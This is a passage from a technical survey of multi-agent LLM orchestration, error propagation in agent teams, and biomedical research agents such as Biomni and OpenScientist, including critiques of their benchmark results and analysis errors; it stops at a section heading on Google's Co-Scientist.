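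Prompting did nearly as well as training on some tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted to direct the three strongest worker models, equalled the trained Conductor on AIME and GPQA Diamond and came within 3 points on BigCodeBench. It trailed by 13.6 points on LiveCodeBench, the only one of the four benchmarks with an earlier version in the Conductor's training data.

### Choosing a model and a skill together

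In *MAESTRO*, Wu, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter orchestrator to answer questions about images. The orchestrator delegates by choosing a model, a skill and a query in a single action. A skill is a packaged procedure for one kind of problem, such as reading charts or counting objects. The orchestrator might pair a chart-reading model with the chart skill, look at the result, and then delegate again or answer. It has at most four turns. The reward is 1 for a correct answer, minus 1 if any part of the attempt breaks the required format.

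All five workers were open models, at least four of them with 9 billion parameters or fewer, so Maestro's gains don't come from calling a frontier model. Maestro averaged 70.1% over ten benchmarks, compared with 69.3% for GPT-5. But it led GPT-5 by 15.5 points on VStar, a test of fine visual detail, and trailed by 18.1 points on MathVision, which has harder mathematics problems. The untrained orchestrator averaged 52.7%, below the 54.7% from answering directly without workers.

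Removing the orchestrator's access to the other models lowered its score by 12.1 points, compared with 2.7 for removing the skills. Removing the format penalty lowered the score by 13.1 points, more than the 8.8 lost by removing the reward for correct answers. Without that reward, the orchestrator was trained only to write valid requests, yet it still averaged about 61%, well above the untrained one. Malformed output also caused much of the trouble with planning in advance.

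### Which decision earned the reward

GRPO as described so far gives one score to a whole attempt. If an orchestrator sets a good first milestone and then plans the second one badly, a wrong final answer counts against both decisions. Comparing separate attempts doesn't show which decision was at fault, because the attempts differ from the start and the workers' outputs vary by chance.

Liu, Luo and colleagues trained E³-Orch with branching attempts instead. For each question, the system first makes two complete attempts. It then picks decisions within them at random and has the orchestrator make each one again, with everything before that point unchanged. If the decision was a milestone, the orchestrator replaces both the milestone and its plan, but if it was a plan, the orchestrator replaces only the plan. The system then reruns everything after that point. With the paper's settings, this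 produces up to 16 branches from the two original attempts. For the question about the cardinal's portrait, the system could keep the first milestone, which identified the sitter, and try several ways of finding out who consecrated him.

Each decision then has its own record of $k$ correct final answers in the $n$ attempts that pass through it. A plain average would give one success in one attempt the same score as four in four. E³-Orch instead estimates the probability that the decision's true success rate is higher than that of a decision with no successes in $n$ attempts:

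$$R_{\text{perf}} = 1 - \frac{B(k+1,\ 2n-k+2)}{B(k+1,\ n-k+1)},$$

where $B$ is the beta function. No successes gives 0.5, one in one gives 0.83, and four in four gives 0.996. Two in four gives 0.92, so a decision that worked half the time can outrank one that worked on its only trial.

Two smaller rewards each have a tenth of the weight. One compares the spending that follows a decision with the spending that follows its alternatives from the same point, and the other checks that milestones and plans are valid and can run. Liu, Luo and colleagues then retrained the system with individual parts of the method removed.

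| Training method | Mathematics (%) | Household and shopping tasks (%) | Research questions (%) | Tokens per task, same order (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 52.3 | 66.5 | 14.2 | 6.2, 3.3, 10.4 |
| Separate attempts, no branching | 48.8 | 62.3 | 10.0 | 7.8, 4.4, 11.8 |
| Plain average of successes | 50.1 | 63.2 | 12.5 | 6.5, 3.3, 10.9 |
| No cost reward | 50.6 | 65.1 | 13.5 | 11.3, 5.7, 12.9 |

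Branching raised scores by 3.5 to 4.2 points and also reduced token use. The cost reward mainly affected token use, which rose by 24% to 82% without it, while scores fell only slightly.

### Can a small model direct larger ones?

An orchestrator can do this on these benchmarks, but its own ability still matters. A 3-billion-parameter Conductor learned to pick the same workers as the 7-billion-parameter version but still scored lower. Nielsen and colleagues attribute the gap to the smaller model's poorer instructions. E³-Orch scored 15.2% on GAIA with a 3-billion-parameter orchestrator and 20.5% with a 7-billion-parameter one.

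The orchestrator also needs information about its workers, which each system provides differently. ToolOrchestra gives it a written description of each model. E³-Orch hides the models' names and provides only rankings by capability and cost, so a well-known name can't sway the choice. In its published configuration, the "weaker" and "stronger" workers are the same 7-billion-parameter model, with twice the context window for the stronger one, so the training was a limited test of choosing between models of different ability. The Conductor refers to its workers by number and learns their strengths through the reward.

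Su and colleagues tested their orchestrator with a new set of models, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o and several mathematics and coding models, each with a new description. Its learned habits carried over, and it still beat the six prompted orchestrators given the same set. But the new set was worse, and the habits didn't make up for that. Its score fell from 37.1% to 22.0% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 80.2% to 48.8% on τ²-Bench, while the average cost rose from 9.2 to 34.8 cents. GPT-5 with only search and a code interpreter had scored higher on both tests for 30.2 cents.

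When Liu, Luo and colleagues added a third, larger worker to E³-Orch without retraining it, its GAIA score rose from 20.5% to 23.1%. The same change lowered the score of MasRouter, a system that assigns models with trained classifiers, from 15.1% to 8.5%. Maestro also improved without retraining, from 52.7% to 59.5% over four further benchmarks, after Wu, Zhai and colleagues added two models and four skills. However, they had designed the skills for those benchmarks, and it is easy to match an "OCR Problem Solver" to a test of reading text in images.

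Nielsen and colleagues gave the Conductor extra training with random subsets of its seven worker models. It then worked well with only the open models or only the proprietary ones. All of these models came from the original seven, so the test does not show how the Conductor would handle a model it had never used.

Changing prices caused the least trouble. With a different provider's price list, Orchestrator-8B scored within 0.3 points of its earlier results on all three benchmarks, and its average cost fell from 9.2 to 7.5 cents. Su and colleagues give no call counts for this test, so the saving may come from lower prices for the same calls rather than different choices.

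## How errors spread between agents, and when more agents help

A mistake in one step can spoil everything built on it, however well an orchestrator chooses its workers. Suppose a task has ten steps, each step needs the previous result, and each comes out right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, all ten steps come out right in only about 60% of runs ($0.95^{10}$). Splitting the steps among ten workers doesn't change this figure. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) points out that because the workers do different subtasks, none can make up for another's mistake, and the task succeeds only if they all do.

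### What a checker adds

Let $p$ be the chance that a worker gets a step right and $c$ the share of errors that a checker catches. If the worker gets one retry after a caught error, the step ends up right with probability

$$p' = p + (1-p)\,c\,p,$$

and a chain of $n$ steps succeeds with probability $(p')^n$. This assumes independent steps, a checker that never rejects a correct result, and a retry that is as likely to succeed as the first attempt and that nobody checks again. The last two rows of the table each drop one of these assumptions.

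| Checker | One step right (%) | All ten steps right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.00 | 60 |
| Catches 20% of errors | 95.95 | 66 |
| Catches 80% of errors | 98.80 | 89 |
| Catches 80%, but also rejects 10% of correct results | 98.33 | 84 |
| Catches 80%, but retries succeed only half the time | 97.00 | 74 |

A checker that shares the worker's blind spots may catch only 20% of errors. If a model misreads a passage because of a false belief from its training, a second copy of the model will probably misread it too and approve the result. Retries have the same weakness, since a worker that failed because it lacked a fact will probably fail again.

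Shared errors also limit voting. Three workers that are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, produce a correct majority 89.6% of the time. If they always fail on the same questions, the vote is still right only 80% of the time. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes voting to improve reliability but acknowledges that it removes random errors, not systematic errors that all the agents share. A verifier, which checks an output against something other than a model's opinion, such as a proof checker or an experiment, is less likely to share the worker's mistakes.

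### What goes wrong in practice

Multi-agent runs also fail in ways that the arithmetic leaves out. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected traces (full records of runs) from seven multi-agent frameworks. With six expert annotators, they used 150 traces to build MAST, a taxonomy of 14 kinds of failure. The human annotators agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An LLM judge, a language model that labelled traces in place of a person, reached 0.77 against the experts. The published collection has 1,642 labelled traces.

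| Group | Share of failures (%) | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2 | An agent disobeys the task specification, repeats a step, or loses the conversation history |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3 | An agent restarts the conversation, fails to ask for clarification, or ignores another agent's input |
| Verification | 23.5 | Nobody checks the output adequately |

These shares don't measure the harm done by dividing the work, because a single agent can also repeat steps or skip a check, as ReAct did when it got stuck in loops. Some failures in the middle group can happen only with a second agent. For example, *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), which applies MAST to agents that can consult a stronger model, found that on software repair tasks the agent often ignored the advice when it hadn't chosen when to consult.

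MAST also leaves out many types of failure. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) compares it with failures that developers reported on GitHub while building and maintaining such systems, and 63% of the reported failures belong to types that MAST does not include. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) adds failures that arise when each agent keeps private information, such as an agent never discovering that another has the needed ability.

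Labels are less certain than a kappa of 0.88 suggests. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators sorted failures into four categories derived from MAST. Their agreement on the main category of each failure was only 0.62 on Fleiss' kappa, the equivalent measure for more than two people. LLM judges also miss faults. *MASIF* (2026) used one to find faults in 1,828 traces, many of them from the MAST collection. Two people then audited 45 of the traces and found 21 more faults, though they independently agreed on only five of these.

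Annotators for *AgentAsk* (2025) examined every message between agents in 824 logs and found that one error passed along a chain of agents could make the whole task fail. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting pipeline in which early stages passed on weak evidence and later stages turned it into a confident probability without checking it. In another of its cases, criticism from other agents eliminated a correct minority view. In such cases, the final answer looks more certain than the evidence justifies.

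### One agent against four kinds of team

To find out when a team is worth having, researchers have to give a single agent the same task and resources. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, did this with 260 combinations of arrangement, model and benchmark. They used nine models, the strongest of which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and compared a single agent with four arrangements:

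- Independent workers never communicate, and an aggregator joins their outputs without comparing them.
- In a centralised team, an orchestrator directs the workers over several rounds and checks what they return.
- In a decentralised team, the workers debate with one another until they reach a consensus.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator but also lets workers exchange some messages directly.

All five had the same prompts and tools. The table gives average scores across models for three of them.

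| Benchmark | Single agent (%) | Independent workers (%) | Centralised team (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (work of a junior financial analyst) | 34.9 | 55 | 63.1 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding information on web pages) | 31.8 | 21 | 31.9 |
| Workbench (office tasks with 16 tools) | 62.9 | 56 | 62.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing faults in real software) | 52.2 | 44.4 | 50.6 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4 | 35.0 | 27.8 |
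| PlanCraft (crafting objects in Minecraft) | 56.8 | 17.0 | 28.2 |

The financial tasks were easy to divide among workers. One could read regulatory news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. A single agent searching these sources one after another covered less material.

On the PlanCraft benchmark, by contrast, all four kinds of team scored at least 39% lower than the single agent. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the wall, in three turns. The centralised team assigned one worker to the recipe, another to an inventory that every worker could already see, and a third to the crafting, which was the only necessary job of the three.

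Debate scored highest on BrowseComp-Plus (34.7%) and Workbench (66.4%). Across all benchmarks and arrangements, the average relative change from using a team was −0.3%. Small differences on SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench mean little because each combination had only 20 tasks, which left an uncertainty of about 20 points either way.

The budgets were not quite equal either. Kim and colleagues matched reasoning tokens, at an average of 4,800 per trial, and the maximum number of turns. But they report that the single agent had 3.1 times as many successes per 1,000 tokens as the centralised team, with nearly the same average success rate, so the team must have used about three times as many tokens in total. The extra tokens make the team's losses stronger evidence against using teams, and may also explain some of its gain on the financial tasks.

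### How far each arrangement amplified errors

Kim and colleagues give an error amplification factor of 17.2 for independent workers, 7.8 for debate, 5.1 for the hybrid and 4.4 for the centralised team. The factor estimates, from tokens in the traces, how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how many more answers were wrong. The paper reports that the multi-agent systems failed on only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as the single agent. Its average success rates imply that independent workers failed on 63.0% of tasks, the centralised team on 53.7% and a single agent on 53.4%, so the ratio to the single agent is 1.18 for independent workers and 1.01 for the centralised team.

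In a regression that also included other measures of coordination, the amplification factor had no significant effect on success ($p = 0.658$). This is weak evidence that amplification doesn't matter, because each arrangement was assigned the same factor on every benchmark, so the regression had only five distinct values of it. The independent arrangement was also easy to beat, because its aggregator did not take even a majority vote and nothing stopped one worker's error from reaching the answer.

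Context omission, where a step overlooks something already established, had a baseline rate of 15.8% to 25.2%, compared with 8.3% in centralised teams. Logical contradictions fell from a baseline of at least 12.3% to 9.1%. An orchestrator that reads every worker's output can catch both kinds of error. The hybrid's additional messages led to more coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, at a rate of 12.4% compared with 1.8% in centralised teams.

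### The 45% rule

Kim and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb. If a single agent already succeeds on more than about 45% of a set of tasks, adding agents tends to hurt performance, and below that it tends to help. In 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, the rule correctly predicted whether the best of the four teams would beat the single agent.

The threshold is a rough estimate. It is the estimated effect of adding agents (0.040) divided by the rate at which that effect shrinks as the single agent improves (0.236). The 95% interval for the effect runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so it could be zero or negative. The rate was no longer statistically significant when the team accounted for correlation between results on the same benchmark.

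Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the rule in about 7,950 simulated customer-service conversations. Their multi-agent team had an orchestrator that talked to the customer, a worker that used the database and another that advised on company policy. Yang and Shi capped the team's total output tokens at a level based on the single agent's use. The models were mostly small and recent, such as GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash.

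The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and subject area that passed the validity checks, and tied in the other. In the main analysis it scored 28 points lower on average, with a 95% interval from 12 to 44. In the two combinations where the rule predicted a benefit, the team scored 13 and 22 points lower. When Yang and Shi removed the cap, the team at best matched the single agent, and used 5.5 times as many tokens to do so.

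Yang and Shi report, however, that their team had a serious handicap. The orchestrator never saw the descriptions of the database tools, and the worker did not exactly follow about three quarters of the orchestrator's orders to change the database. Yang and Shi built a fix but did not run it on the full test. Their result is therefore as much evidence about the harm from a poor handover as about teams in general, but it does show that a team doesn't always help when a single agent is weak.

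### Is it the teamwork or the extra attempts?

A team also makes more model calls than a single agent, and extra calls help even when the agents never communicate. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) audited nine studies to separate the effect of extra calls from that of communication. Of 123 multi-agent results that beat a single attempt by one model, 53 lost their advantage when compared with repeated attempts. On average, the multi-agent systems scored 4.2 points lower than baselines with a matched budget, such as repeated attempts.

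In one of the audited experiments, Choi and colleagues (2025) compared a debate among five agents with a simple majority vote over the agents' first answers, given before they had read one another's. Across 14 combinations of model and benchmark, a single attempt scored 67.0% on average, the debate 71.5%, and the vote 74.7%. The debate used more computation than the vote, and its improvement over a single attempt is not evidence that discussion helped, since voting without discussion improved the score more.

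Even a five-way vote is a lenient comparison, because debating agents have to read each other's messages. If $K$ agents debate for $T$ rounds, and output makes up a share $r$ of the tokens in a single attempt, the debate costs as much as

$$k = KT + (T-1)K(K-1)r$$

separate attempts. Five agents over two rounds, with $r = 0.5$, cost as much as 20 attempts.

Discussion can lower accuracy because it changes right answers as well as wrong ones. *PACE* includes a simple model of this. Say that in each round an agent with a wrong answer corrects it with probability $a$, and an agent with a right answer abandons it with probability $b$. The round reduces average accuracy whenever accuracy is already above

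$$p^* = \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

With invented values of $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.1$, the threshold is 75%. Agents that start at 60% rise to 66% after one round, while agents that start at 80% fall to 78%. This calculation leaves out how many of the other agents are right, which surely matters in a real debate. Still, it suggests one reason discussion might help weak models and harm strong ones.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave single-agent and multi-agent systems equal budgets of thinking tokens, not counting prompts and final answers. On questions that need several connected facts, the single agent was best or tied at every budget except the smallest. They argue that a message can't contain more information about the answer than its sender had, and usually contains less. A single agent with everything in its context avoids this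 loss if it uses that context well.

### Tasks that suit several agents

That proviso fails when the material is too long for one context window, because losing some detail in workers' summaries is better than never reading the text. *PACE* gives a more general condition. Let $Y$ be the right answer, $X_{\text{shared}}$ what every agent can read, and $X_1, \ldots, X_K$ what only one agent can read. If

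$$I(Y; X_1, \ldots, X_K \mid X_{\text{shared}}) = 0,$$

meaning that the private material holds no information about the answer beyond the shared material, then no exchange of messages can add any. Giving five copies of a model the same prompt and different job titles meets this description. Their discussion may still help, but only as another way to spend computation. Workers that each search different databases do have something to tell one another.

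Different evidence helps only if the agents pass it on and use it properly. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested an open model on Hidden Profile, a task that splits the relevant facts among the agents. Debate beat a pool of separate attempts with a smaller budget, but it did worse than random guessing among the four choices.

Quick, reliable checking is the other strong argument for a team. In *WybeCoder* (2026), models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 write programs together with proofs that the programs are correct, and a proof checker decides whether each proof holds. Several agents working on shared material kept benefiting from more computation on one attempt until about 1,200 model calls, whereas a single sequential agent did better to start again after only 22. The checker prevents agents from building on a false proof, however many of them accept it. Most research claims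 cannot be tested as quickly or with as much certainty.

Teams of agents are less suited to long chains of dependent steps, because little of the work can be done in parallel and every handover can introduce an error. They also have trouble with shared state. When several agents edit the same code or laboratory plan, one agent's change can make another's assumptions false, and keeping them all informed uses tokens they need for the work. A single agent at least has the record of its own changes in one place.

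Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to their results and estimate that the number of turns grows roughly with the 1.7th power of the number of agents, so ten agents would need about 157 turns where a single agent took 7. They conclude that, with a fixed budget, a team of more than three or four agents leaves each agent too little for reasoning. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found a higher optimum in web development, where tokens per agent were lowest at around eight agents. The two figures do not conflict, because total token use in that study could rise with the size of the team. Neither figure is a safe guide to the right number of agents for a literature search, where the parts may hardly depend on one another.

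### Do better models make orchestration unnecessary?

Several findings suggest that they will, at least for many tasks. Every handover uses tokens and risks losing information, so a team adds less as a single model becomes more capable. The 45% rule, though uncertain, describes this pattern. Sakana's Conductor also lost most of its lead once the individual models could reason at full length. Longer context windows remove one of the original reasons for splitting the work. On this view, much of today's orchestration makes up for weaknesses that the next model won't have.

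Cemri and colleagues disagree, and conjecture that better base models will not remove all the failures in MAST. They compare multi-agent systems with human organisations, which can fail badly through poor structure even when their members are capable. Their experiments give this some support. With the same model, adding a verification step raised task success by 15.6% in one test, and clearer roles raised it by 9.4% in another. But these gains don't show that a better-organised team would beat one strong agent with the same budget.

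Stronger models also take on harder work. The 45% rule concerns success on a particular set of tasks, so a new model may no longer need help with last year's questions but still need it to review ten thousand papers. A stronger model can also be a better orchestrator or worker. Even the newest models that Liu, Huang and colleagues tested did better with feedback after each step.

An orchestrator can decide question by question whether to divide the work among agents. Cui and colleagues trained Uno-Orchestra to divide only the harder questions, with nine possible workers that included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. It averaged 77.0% over 13 benchmarks, about 16% better than the strongest multi-agent workflow in the comparison, at roughly a tenth of the cost per question. However, its training to decide when to divide a task relied on examples with checkable answers, which open research rarely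 provides.

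## How a research agent finds and uses scientific tools

A biologist looking for the gene that causes a disease may need a gene database, a statistics package, a program that predicts protein structures and a literature search. Biology has hundreds of such resources, and describing them all in a prompt would fill much of the context window with irrelevant text. HuggingGPT shortened its list by keeping the most downloaded models, but popularity is a poor guide in research, where the right tool may have few users.

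Biomni, a biomedical agent from Stanford University, chooses tools by their relevance to the question. Huang, Zhang and colleagues described it in a June 2025 preprint, and *Science* published a later version in July 2026.

### Building the catalogue

To find out which tools biologists use, the team had a language model read 100 recent papers from each of the 25 subject categories on bioRxiv, a server for biology preprints. For each paper, the model listed the tasks, software and databases needed to reproduce the work. The team kept the fields closest to drug discovery and clinical medicine and narrowed the list to about 1,900 recurring tasks. People then went through these by hand, removing duplicates and anything a few lines of code could do.

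Scientists and coding agents turned the remaining tasks into 150 tools, including laboratory protocols and specialised prediction models. Each tool had to pass a test case and return a detailed log that a language model could read. The team also installed 105 software packages in one shared environment, which avoids a common cause of failure. When Wu and colleagues tested their Medical AI Scientist on 57 research problems, code from general-purpose models got stuck on runtime errors or stopped because of how the computing environment was set up.

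Biomni's agent has two ways to use its 59 databases. It can load some as local tables. Each large online database, such as ClinVar, which records the medical significance of genetic variants, has a single function that accepts a question in plain language. A language model inside the function turns the question into a database query. Developers therefore don't need to write a tool for every kind of lookup, but this adds another point at which a model can misread the question.

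Stanford University's July press release, *Meet Biomni* (2026), gives the same three counts as the preprint. Refractor's *First 'co-scientist' agent set to rapidly accelerate biomedical discoveries* reports that the project's website listed 82 tools, 108 packages and 68 databases at the launch on 10 July 2026. Huang and colleagues warn that a catalogue built from recent papers can miss older methods that are still useful.

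### Choosing tools for one question

When a question arrives, a separate model selects the relevant tools, datasets and packages from the catalogue for the working agent to use. In the preprint's example, a user has a file of gene activity in single cells and asks whether the genes whose activity differs between groups of cells tend to belong to cancer pathways. The selection includes Scanpy, a package for analysing single-cell data, and gseapy, which tests whether a list of genes contains more members of a pathway than expected by chance.

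The agent then writes a checklist: group the cells and find the genes that differ, load the known cancer gene sets, run the test, and compare the result with the literature. It writes code for the first item, runs it, reads the output, and revises the checklist if needed.

If the selection leaves out the best tool, the agent may write a cruder substitute without any sign that a tool is missing. A benchmark score for the whole system does not show how often this happens. DeepLearning.AI's article *A Research Agent for All Biology* describes another safeguard, in which a second copy of the model checks each intermediate result and has the agent redo the step if it made something up or followed a poor procedure. The second copy probably misses many of the same problems the agent does.

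### Why the agent writes code

Biomni's agent writes short programs in Python, R or Bash (a language for giving commands to an operating system) instead of making one tool call at a time. Suppose a researcher has 458 files and wants the same calculation for each. With one call per file, the model would make 458 requests and read 458 results. A program can loop through the files, and the model can read just the summary. The program can also skip a file that lacks a required column, run steps in parallel, or pass a large table from one package to another without the model reading it.

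Code also lets the agent use a package's many functions without a separate tool description for each. On eight sets of research tasks, such as diagnosing rare diseases and labelling cell types, the agent typically used no more than four of the specialised tools per task but up to eight software packages. However, free-form code is harder to restrict than a request with fixed fields, and it can do the wrong calculation without producing an error message.

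Huang and colleagues tested the value of code by replacing Biomni's code-based planning with a ReAct-style chain of actions. Across eight test sets, the full system scored an average of 20.4% higher in relative terms, but one set, with a gain of 93.6%, accounted for more than half of the total. The median gain was 8% and the smallest was 0.2%.

### Biomni's results

On the same eight sets, Biomni scored 402.3% higher on average than its underlying model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without tools. This average means little because it omits a set on which the model alone scored zero, and about three quarters of it comes from one set on which Biomni scored 21 times as high. An agent that, like Biomni, could call functions and run code is a fairer comparison. Biomni's average gain over that agent was 43.0%, and its median gain was 19.4%.

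Two further tests compared Biomni with human experts. Biomni answered 74.4% of questions about biological databases correctly, compared with 74.7% for the experts and 40.8% for the coding agent. On questions about DNA and protein sequences, Biomni scored 81.9% and the experts 78.8%. The team had refined Biomni's tools on 45 questions from the same benchmark before testing it on 315 others, so these scores are for kinds of questions Biomni had been prepared for. On 52 biomedical questions from Humanity's Last Exam, without such preparation, Biomni scored 17.3% and the coding agent 12.8%, a difference of about two questions.

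According to epocrates' *Stanford open-source AI agent runs biomedical lab research* (2026), the *Science* version of the Biomni paper covers more than 400 tasks and reports that Biomni matched senior scientists at diagnosing rare diseases, identifying disease-causing genes and finding new uses for drugs.

Huang and colleagues also tested molecular cloning, which here means inserting a piece of DNA into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria can copy. Biomni, Claude 3.7, a master's student and a postdoctoral researcher with more than five years' experience each wrote protocols for the same tasks. In blind scoring, Biomni matched the postdoctoral researcher and beat the student. The preprint lists 10 tasks and one senior expert for this study in its results section, but 20 tasks and three experts in its methods.

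In a laboratory test, a scientist asked Biomni how to insert a gene-editing guide sequence into a standard plasmid and followed its protocol exactly. The scientist sequenced DNA from two bacterial colonies, and both had the correct insert. People chose the goal and did all the physical work. According to epocrates, Biomni's developers describe this as a single demonstration, not a systematic benchmark.

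In another case, a scientist gave Biomni detailed instructions for analysing about 336,000 cell nuclei from developing human skeletons. The agent finished in just over five hours, fixing errors in its code along the way, and recovered known relationships between genes. It also reported three regulators of skeletal development as new, although one of them, PBX1, is already well established, as Huang and colleagues point out.

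### A common interface for many agents

Biomni's developers built its catalogue for their own agent. ToolUniverse, from the Zitnik Lab (2026) at Harvard, is an open platform that gives AI agents access to many scientific tools and databases. With a common interface, a developer describes each tool once in a standard format, and any agent that supports the format can call it. If ten agents each needed a separate connection to each of a hundred tools, developers would need to write a thousand connections. With a shared format, they write 110, one for each agent and one for each tool.

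A common format works best for tools with a few clear inputs and outputs. Large software packages fit it less well, which is why Biomni's developers left them as code. A common format also doesn't make results comparable, since two tools can both return a "score" but measure different things.

An agent can also learn about its tools through training. In July 2026 the Zitnik Lab announced ATHENA, an agent it had trained to reason about medical treatments, using reinforcement learning with 212 biomedical tools.

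OpenScientist (Roberts, Abrams and colleagues, 2026) is an open-source co-scientist that connects its tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking models to outside programs. It also has a public collection of skills, the kind of packaged procedure that Maestro's orchestrator chose from. It runs on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and works in ten rounds by default. In each round it reviews its findings, analyses the user's data with Python, searches the medical literature and updates a file of findings. After the last round, it writes a report from that file. A run typically costs less than ten dollars.

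### OpenScientist's case studies

Experts assessed four featured case studies in the March 2026 preprint.

| Subject | Data | Main result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood tests for Alzheimer's disease | 325 people | Same best marker as a separate human analysis | Early runs treated blank cells as zero |
| Survival and blood proteins | 500 people | Concordance of 0.796, compared with 0.615 from age and sex alone | Overconfident biological explanations |
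| Protein tangles in brain cells | Cells from 8 donors | A possible mechanism for changes in acidity inside cells | Gave weight to a gene whose activity differed by about 1% |
| Multiple myeloma, a blood cancer | 99 samples, then 162 from another group | Three of four hypotheses held in the second group | Some hypotheses kept support after the team shuffled the labels |

Concordance is the share of comparable pairs of people in which the model predicted a higher risk for the person who died first, so guessing scores 0.5. The survival model ranked third among published models tested on the same data.

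In the Alzheimer's study, an ordinary data error spread through the analysis. Blank cells marked participants who had no brain scan result. OpenScientist treated the blanks as zeros, which put those participants in the group without amyloid, the protein that the scan detects. All later calculations of how well a blood test predicted the scan result therefore included people who didn't have one. The code raised no error. The system also counted duplicate records as separate people and used a cutoff from the literature instead of the study's own.

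Roberts and colleagues ran this analysis ten times, correcting the instructions and the data as they found errors. The agreement with the human analysis comes from the final run, so it shows what the system can do after experts have found and fixed its mistakes.

To control for false patterns in the myeloma study, Roberts and colleagues gave OpenScientist the second dataset along with a copy with the disease-stage labels shuffled. It found 6,653 differences in gene activity between stages in the real data and 582 in the shuffled copy. In their results section, they report no support in the copy for the three hypotheses that held in the real data, but in their discussion they acknowledge that some hypotheses kept statistical support in the copy. A single shuffle can preserve part of a real pattern by chance, so repeating the shuffle many times would give a better control.

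In both datasets, OpenScientist also rejected one of its earlier hypotheses, about which disease stage brings the largest change. The second rejection was based on shuffled labels, which can't provide evidence about disease stages, though Roberts and colleagues treat it as a replication.

The system also fails to correct for the number of statistical tests it runs across rounds. If it ran one independent test per round on pure noise, at the usual 5% threshold, ten rounds would produce at least one false finding about 40% of the time ($1 - 0.95^{10}$).

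The version that *Nature Medicine* published in November 2026 has a fifth case, a blinded comparison of protein data. The analysis plan was fixed in advance, and OpenScientist's results agreed with an independent human analysis, according to Frontier's *An open agentic AI co-scientist for clinical and biomedical discovery* (2026). This is stronger evidence than the Alzheimer's study because nobody could adjust the plan to fit the result. Frontier also points out that none of the five cases compared what researchers find with and without the system. The savings of weeks or months per analysis are the scientists' own estimates.

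### When a specialised model's output misleads

Some tools in these catalogues are AI models other than language models. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. It learned to do this from structures that scientists had determined by experiment. A language model can repeat published descriptions of a protein's shape, but it can't reliably calculate the position of each atom.

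AlphaFold 2 also estimates how reliable its predictions are. It gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100 for the structure immediately around it. A separate table, the predicted aligned error, estimates how far out of place one part of the protein may be relative to another, in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre). An orchestrator that ignores this table can draw badly wrong conclusions about how the parts are arranged.

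Suppose a protein has two compact parts of 150 amino acids each, joined by a flexible strand of 40. The compact parts score 92 and the strand 38, so the average is about 86, which looks good. The predicted structure has a gap between the compact parts, and the orchestrator uses a docking program, which predicts how molecules fit together, to place a drug there. The program returns its best fit, as it would for almost any gap, and the orchestrator reports a promising drug target.

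However, the predicted error between the two parts is 25 ångströms, more than the width of a typical drug molecule. AlphaFold has predicted the shape of each part well but not their relative positions, so the gap may not exist. The average score does not reflect this because it measures only local structure. A simple program could prevent the mistake by blocking docking when the predicted error across a gap exceeds a set limit.

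Confidence scores don't reflect every limit of the training data. AlphaFold 2 was trained mainly on stable, folded proteins, and it often predicts nearly the same shape for a protein with or without a harmful mutation. An orchestrator that compared the two predictions might wrongly conclude that the mutation is harmless.

Biomni misread sensor data in its best-known case. A researcher gave it 458 files from wearable glucose and temperature sensors. According to Stanford University, the work took 40 minutes, and Jure Leskovec, the senior author, estimates that a person would have needed 60 hours or more. The agent reported that "core body temperature" rose by an average of 2.19 °C after meals, with a median of 1.10 °C and a range from −0.11 to 15.56 °C.

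Core temperature is normally about 37 °C, so the largest rise would bring it to nearly 53 °C, which nobody could survive. Even the average rise would mean a fever after meals. Huang and colleagues state in their methods section that the sensors measured skin temperature. Skin can warm by several degrees because of clothing, exercise or a hot room, so the figures do not show that eating caused the change. A comparison with the same hours on days without a meal would have been a better test. Huang and colleagues had people check the agent's findings against its code and records, but they still report the change in the preprint as a rise in core body temperature.

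## How Google's Co-Scientist generates and ranks hypotheses

A new hypothesis usually has no data to check it against yet, so a system that writes many hypotheses needs another way to decide which ones deserve a scientist's time. Google's Co-Scientist uses a tournament in which a language model compares hypotheses two at a time. The results influence which ones the system develops further and which ones it presents to the scientist.

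Gottweis and colleagues described the system in a February 2025 preprint. *Nature* published a later account, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, on 19 May 2026. That day, Google DeepMind (2026) still summarised the method as generating, debating and evolving hypotheses. According to Google Cloud's *Accelerate research and development with Co-Scientist agent*, the product version is for work such as finding new uses for approved drugs, proposing drug targets and explaining biological mechanisms.

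### From a research goal to a queue of tasks

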